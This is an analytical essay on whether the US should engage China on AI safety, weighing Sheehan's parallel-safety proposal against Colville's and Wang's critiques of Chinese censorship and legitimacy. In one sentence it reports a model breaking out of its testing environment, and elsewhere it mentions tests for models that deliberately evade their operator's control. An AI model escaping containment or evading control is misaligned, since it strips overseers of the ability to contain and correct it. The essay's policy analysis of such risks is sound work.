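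At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi was more explicit than the plenum had been, calling for constant work on measures "to forestall loss of control". The quotation appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of encouraging Chinese statements compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that warns about superhuman AI. Xi was speaking about global governance to an international audience, so the doubts about China's motives at Bletchley apply here too.

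### The test that Chinese models must pass

In July 2025 Colville, who had interviewed Sheehan the year before, sharply criticized this line of research in a piece for the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media. He argued that Western researchers and developers were too ready to believe that China had come to share their idea of AI safety. He named Sheehan, Singer and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Clark had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us".

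Colville's main example was a safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed in December 2024. They promised to test their models, and Singer saw this as a "surprising consensus" with American developers about guarding against catastrophic risks. Colville thought a standard for generative AI was a better guide to what the companies meant by safety. The CAC had been preparing it since at least February 2024 and released it in March 2025. Ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to it, along with two scientists who had written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan.

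The standard requires developers to guard against 31 "main safety and security risks". The first risks listed are violations of "core socialist values", including "undermining national unity and social stability". Each developer must also write at least 2,000 test questions, covering every language its service supports and every kind of content it generates, and update them at least once a month. One of the main bodies involved in drafting the standard helped produce sample questions, which companies could buy as a supplement. These treat advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as a possible form of "terrorism and extremism". Colville acknowledges that some of the 31 risks match international standards and that the tests offer users some protection, but he finds that both put the regime's political security first.

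TC260 circulated an early draft of the requirements in October 2023, and the version now in force took effect on 1 November 2025. The draft required that less than 4 percent of the sampled training data be objectionable and that more than 90 percent of a model's answers be acceptable. Those thresholds make sense for political content, where an occasional forbidden answer does limited damage, but they would be a strange way to test for catastrophic risks, since a model that gave usable instructions for a weapon one time in ten would be extremely dangerous.

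Colville also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture, a subject that the sample questions treat as a danger to national unity. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 named no programs and responded that the government was working hard to preserve the traditions of all ethnic groups. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some but added praise for official projects. When he asked about democratization in Taiwan, Zhipu's model responded that no such process existed. These few examples show that political requirements affect answers given to foreigners in English, though not how often. DeepSeek's answer came through an outside provider, so the cause was probably the model's training rather than a filter in the company's own app.

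Sheehan largely agrees with Colville, his critic, about what China enforces. Three months after Colville's article, Sheehan and Singer wrote in their own article on the framework that political content control would probably remain the top priority in China's binding AI rules. Sheehan had told Colville in 2024 that the CAC remained "very, very hands-on", constantly testing companies' models and adjusting what it would accept. He claims that concern about catastrophic risks has developed alongside these controls, which is compatible with most of what Colville reports.

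Sheehan and Colville disagree about the pledge. Colville infers from the overlap between signatories and drafters that the companies meant the same thing by "safety" in both documents. But they may not have, since a company can use *anquan* to mean censorship when it deals with the CAC and catastrophic risks when it deals with foreign developers. On the other hand, Sheehan's evidence for the newer meaning comes from papers, speeches, one ambiguous clause and a voluntary framework, while Colville can point to a test that companies must pass before launching a model. Neither cites a case in which the CAC rejected a model because it could help someone build a weapon.

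A deeper disagreement is over what counts as a catastrophe. Colville points out that some Western writers on AI safety count authoritarian governments' use of AI to shape public opinion as a catastrophic risk. On that view, a standard under which developers train models to repeat the party's positions adds to one of the dangers that frontier AI safety is supposed to prevent, and better protection against weapons would not make up for it.

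### Chinese reactions to calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slowing, or "pacing", the development of frontier AI. His essay also urged the United States to preserve its lead over China by tightening controls on chip exports and stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the output of American ones. China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering", and the *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper, called it a "Cold War script".

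In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) found skepticism about a slowdown in much of the Chinese technology and policy community. Some skeptics doubted Amodei's motives and others doubted that a slowdown could work. Sheehan and Zhuang distinguish this skepticism from rejection, which would rule out a slowdown on geopolitical grounds, and they thought some observers were mistaken to conclude that China had rejected any cooperation on AI safety. In private conversations, some influential policy experts told Sheehan and Zhuang that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing as a response.

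The timing of the official reaction supports their reading. Sam Altman of OpenAI, executives at Anthropic and more than a thousand employees of AI companies all raised the idea of a slowdown in June and July. Chinese media covered some of these statements, but the government did not respond. It attacked only after Amodei combined the proposal with measures against China. The private conversations are weaker evidence, because readers do not know who the experts were, and Chinese experts who talk to an American think tank may be unusually open to the idea.

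Distrust of motives was common. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, a *Global Times* report (Qi, 2026), quoted Chinese experts who thought both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. In a blog post translated by Irene Zhang (2026) in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu called AI competition a "cruel arms race" and expected AI to match his own specialized programming skills within a year. But he feared a future in which a few companies kept the best AI for themselves, and he particularly did not want Anthropic to be one of them.

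Official concern about the dangers of AI continued to grow. In mid-November, the party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals of its own that threatened human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. However, the article did not call for slowing AI development, and it may represent only the journal's view.

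Wen Gao, whose 2021 paper had been Sheehan's first sign of change, became the hardest case for Sheehan and Zhuang two weeks after they published. He told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict it "because of one concern or another". Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, adds that Gao wanted regulation to focus on making AI trustworthy. Someone who distrusts Amodei might accept a slowdown if another person proposed it without the export controls, but Gao's objection would apply to that proposal too.

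## The case for limited engagement and the objection that it legitimizes repression

Sheehan's proposal for the two governments does not depend on China accepting a slowdown. It also involves less than the word "engagement" suggests, because people use that word for at least four activities that require very different amounts of contact with Chinese officials.

| Activity | Sheehan's position |
|---|---|
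| Studying China's rules | In favor; it needs no Chinese consent |
| Borrowing regulatory tools | In favor of learning from some tools, against copying China's approach |
| Exchanging safety techniques | In favor where a technique adds much more safety than capability |
| Negotiating binding agreements | A bonus if it happens; agreements "with real teeth" are probably out of reach for now |

In July 2026 Sheehan proposed what he called "AI safety in parallel". The United States and China would each keep developing AI and reduce its risks for the sake of their own security, whatever the other did. They would also exchange limited information, so that both build safer systems and each knows more about the other's safeguards. He would keep sensitive subjects for the official dialogue that Trump and Xi had agreed to start, while the rest could go to Track II dialogues between experts who do not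 represent their governments. Sheehan expects decisions inside each country to matter more than anything the two agree on, and he admits that the approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

His case rests on five premises, and a reader could accept some of them while rejecting others.

### Learning from rules built for censorship

Borrowing tools assumes that a government can learn from how a Chinese regulation works while rejecting what it requires. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, praises a method that the Chinese government calls "small, fast, flexible". Officials issue narrow rules quickly, reuse the tools from earlier rules, and leave many details to technical standards. Sheehan writes that the regulators knew little about algorithms when they began meeting companies in 2022, but that after years of designing tests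 and reviewing the results, they understand the technology much better and enforce the rules more reasonably.

Critics can answer that tools built for censorship keep some of that purpose when other countries adopt them. Flexible rules give officials wide discretion, which helps them keep up with the technology but also lets them change what speech they tolerate without explaining why. An American agency would need published criteria and some right of appeal, which would slow it down. The most useful practice, frequent technical contact between regulators and developers, does not have to come from China. As Sheehan points out, the U.S. Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already works with OpenAI and Anthropic on testing models for security risks.

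Many Americans oppose AI regulation because they think it would let China win. Trump gave that reason in May 2026 when he called off the signing of an executive order on AI. In June he signed a slimmer version that lets developers volunteer powerful models for government testing thirty days before release instead of ninety. Sheehan replied that China had largely caught up with the United States during four years under the world's most burdensome AI rules. In July he wrote that the rules "didn't dramatically slow down innovation".

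He concedes that the rules burdened companies. Some waited months for permission to release a model, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. He also doesn't credit the rules for China's progress, which he attributes mainly to capital, researchers and computing power. But if those matter so much more than policy, China could have caught up even if regulation had slowed it considerably, and nobody knows how its companies would have done under lighter rules. Officials had also softened the draft generative AI rules when growth was at risk. The Chinese record refutes the claim that a country cannot both regulate AI heavily and advance quickly, but it doesn't show that the rules did little to slow China down.

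### Influence through borrowed ideas

In his February 2024 paper, Sheehan argues that Chinese policymakers' willingness to absorb foreign ideas gives Americans a channel for engagement "and even influence". The sociologists whose work informed the protections for delivery riders often cited American academics, such as Nick Seaver, who developed the concept of "algorithms as culture". Tencent's report on deep synthesis reviewed American and European bills on deepfakes.

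The Americans in these cases, however, did their work for reasons other than influencing China, and Chinese readers took what they wanted from it, sometimes changing its purpose. New York's directory, one possible model for the algorithm registry, lets residents see which algorithms their government uses, whereas the Chinese registry covers companies. A foreign idea can therefore affect the form of a Chinese rule without bringing the limits on government that inspired the idea. These cases are a good reason to publish research openly, but a weaker reason to hold official talks.

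### Safety techniques worth giving a rival

Sheehan thinks some safety techniques are worth sharing even with an adversary. In the August 2024 article, he cited a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union for preventing accidental nuclear detonations. This technology did not make Soviet weapons more destructive, and an accidental explosion could have started a war. He acknowledged that AI had no equivalent when he wrote and that any exchange would face enormous technical, strategic and political obstacles.

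Sheehan's 2026 candidates for technical exchange are methods of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade its operator's control. These methods are harder to separate from the dangerous technology than a safety device is from a bomb, because learning to test for an ability can be close to learning to build it. Sheehan would weigh how much a technique improves safety against how much it improves capability. If it makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he writes, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. Where direct technical exchange is too risky, the two sides can discuss their broader approaches to testing.

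The figures are only an illustration, and they can't be checked because nobody has a common scale for safety and capability. They also leave out how developers respond. Suppose a technique cuts the chance of an accident from each released model by 25 percent, and the developer, feeling safer, releases a third more models. The expected number of accidents would stay the same (0.75 × 4/3 = 1).

The precedent may not appeal to Chinese officials either. In the Townhall opinion column *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), the writer recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how long the United States and the Soviet Union took to build toward nuclear coordination after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

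### Confidence without trust

Sheehan thinks dialogue is useful even between governments that do not trust each other. Leaders who know nothing about the other side's tests and guardrails will assume that it has abandoned safety to win, which gives them a reason to do the same. He expects talks to show whether Chinese officials understand the technology and its risks, because a long discussion often reveals who has thought seriously about a problem. He does not expect talks to show whether those officials are honest.

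The first official US-China AI dialogue, held in Geneva in 2024, partly supports his view. Singer (2026) recounts in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift export controls. The meeting made no meaningful progress, but the Americans learned what the Chinese side wanted.

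Singer thinks the Chinese side now takes extreme risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-affiliated research institute, has developed its own tests for them, and Jack Clark of Anthropic said the results resembled his company's. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* says that the lab's head, Zhou Bowen, leads a new Chinese working group on technical standards for AI safety and security.

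Sheehan admits that understanding a danger does not guarantee action. A government that understands how AI could help with weapons may also want that help for itself. Former officials told Chow (2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*) that US-China AI talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials could presumably learn similar things about the United States.

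### Keeping chips out of the bargain

Sheehan and Singer both reject "chips for safety", a deal in which the United States would loosen its export controls on AI chips and China would promise to do more on safety. Sheehan argues that making AI safe takes sustained work on problems that keep changing, and that a government that did it only as a concession would do it badly. He writes that if Chinese officials want only such a deal, the Americans should walk away.

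Looser chip controls may be what China most wants, and it has less reason to attend talks that don't offer that prospect. The controls also feed suspicion. Sheehan and Zhuang report that Chinese state media read Amodei's essay as a plan to hold Chinese companies back and then build a global safety regime without China. Keeping chips out of the talks avoids some of this suspicion, but Chinese officials will still know the controls exist.

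### What the 2026 summits produced

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed to begin a new round of AI safety talks. When Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would next meet by November. The technology policy group SCSP (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, noted that neither side had agreed to slow anything down. Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same.

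In Shenzhen on 19 November, the US and Chinese leaders agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the meeting. This fits Sheehan's view that talks can continue without concessions on chips, although such a vague agreement required little of either side.

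Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, criticized the September summit for "opulent inaction". While the heads of AI companies attended a state dinner for Xi, he wrote, OpenAI was pausing the training of its most capable models because one had broken out of its testing environment. That week Trump also compared concerns about AI safety to "hoaxes" in a speech at the United Nations. Prescott, who like Sheehan writes for Carnegie, doubted the significance of the incident channel, which might only mean that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and a Chinese vice premier would answer each other's calls.

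Prescott thinks some understanding with China, "even in parallel", could reduce the risk. But his criticism exposes a weakness in Sheehan's proposal, which relies on each government acting at home. Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage AI, "not rein it in". If American policy goes no further than voluntary testing, talks with China cannot make up for the lack of action at home.

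### The legitimacy objection

Prescott wanted the two leaders to do more together. Other critics object to the talks themselves, as they did before Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. Forrest and Devlin (2023), in *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*, reported a revolt in the governing Conservative Party. Truss, a former prime minister, said the Chinese state had "used and abused technology to aid its oppression of millions". She also said no reasonable person expected it to abide by anything agreed at such a summit. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, said the government's stance "smells of appeasement".

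Prime Minister Rishi Sunak answered that any serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. His government kept Chinese officials out of the summit's second day, which it reserved for like-minded countries. Bob Seely, a Conservative member of Parliament who favored a tougher China policy, supported the invitation but saw a risk that China would "see what everyone is up to" and then go its own way.

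When Western officials and scholars treat China as an experienced and responsible regulator of AI, they give a censoring government recognition that it can cite to countries still deciding how to regulate. The human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argues that China is promoting a model of AI governance based on sovereignty and cooperation between states. China's 2025 action plan for global governance mentions privacy and data security but leaves out freedom of expression and access to information. Wang does not discuss safety talks, but her argument extends to them, because a dialogue between two governments that excludes the people one of them censors resembles the model she opposes.

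Talks about "safety" could also help make censorship respectable. Because *anquan* covers political content as well as catastrophic risks, China could present a joint commitment to AI safety as approval of the tests its companies already have to pass. Colville's criticism of Western researchers supports this concern.

Technical help could also aid repression. Wang describes output filtering as part of the censorship that Chinese law requires of developers, and she cites research finding that China uses language models in minority languages to deepen surveillance. The effects reach other countries too. A chatbot in Uganda built on Alibaba's Qwen-3 repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government. In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), Steven Feldstein, another Carnegie scholar, found that governments in at least 75 of 176 countries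 were using AI for surveillance. Chinese companies supplied the technology in 63 countries and American companies in 32.

### What Sheehan concedes and how he can reply

Sheehan accepts many of the facts behind this objection. He ranks information control first among the motives for China's rules, and he writes that many parts of the Chinese approach conflict with American values on free speech and the state's power over companies. He also concedes that the rules protect Chinese citizens from companies but not from the party-state.

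This gap limits how much safety talks could help people in China. Even if the CAC adopted every American testing method, it would apply them to companies' products, and the police would be as free as before to use AI against dissidents.

Sheehan does not discuss legitimacy in his July essay, but parts of it can serve as a reply to the objection. He defends engagement as self-protection, arguing that an AI catastrophe in China could spread across borders, so Americans would gain from safer Chinese systems whatever they think of the Communist Party. He also says that the United States should not copy China's approach and need not trust its government. These points answer the charge that engagement is naive better than the charge that it confers legitimacy, because a government can gain standing from talks with people who distrust it.

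Some further replies follow from his argument, although he does not make them. Studying a regulation does not give official recognition to the people who wrote it. A private technical meeting gives them less recognition than a state dinner, and negotiators can name a specific hazard, such as help with biological weapons, instead of signing a general statement about "safety". Refusing to talk would also do little to loosen Chinese censorship. These replies work better for Track II than for the official dialogue, which the White House announced as an achievement of the September summit.

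### A pathogen test and an output filter

The strength of the objection depends on what the two countries exchange. They could share a method for testing whether a model can help design a dangerous pathogen, which would be of almost no use to a censor. Such a test needs tasks for the model, a way to get its best performance, expert grading, and a threshold at which the developer must add safeguards. It fits Sheehan's premises well because a pathogen released in one country could kill people in the other, China's 2025 risk framework already covers biological weapons, and each country can run the test at home without trusting the other.

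The main danger is that the test could help someone build the ability it detects, because developers can also train a model on detailed tasks with expert answers. Singer would let the two sides discuss how to organize red teams, which deliberately try to make a model misbehave. He would withhold specialist knowledge in fields such as biology, as well as the prompts testers use to extract sensitive data. He also wants the government to consult the companies that build frontier models, so that officials do not accidentally give away secrets. These limits make the exchange less useful but still worthwhile, and it benefits the party-state's standing only through the recognition that comes with any official meeting.

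A method for filtering a model's outputs is a harder case. One common filter is a second model that checks each answer and blocks any in a forbidden category. Developers set the categories through the examples they train it on, so the same method can block instructions for making a nerve agent or an account of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. Making a filter harder to trick makes it better at stopping both a terrorist and a student who wants to read about 1989.

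Sheehan's rule would allow this exchange, since a good filter could make a model much safer without making it more capable, an even better ratio than 25 to 2. The rule fails here because it weighs safety only against capability and ignores repression. Chinese companies already filter their models' answers, so foreign help might not strengthen censorship much, but for the same reason it might not add much safety. A stricter rule would also exclude techniques that a censor would want, including improved filters. Even that would have a limited effect, since American companies publish some of their research on filters.
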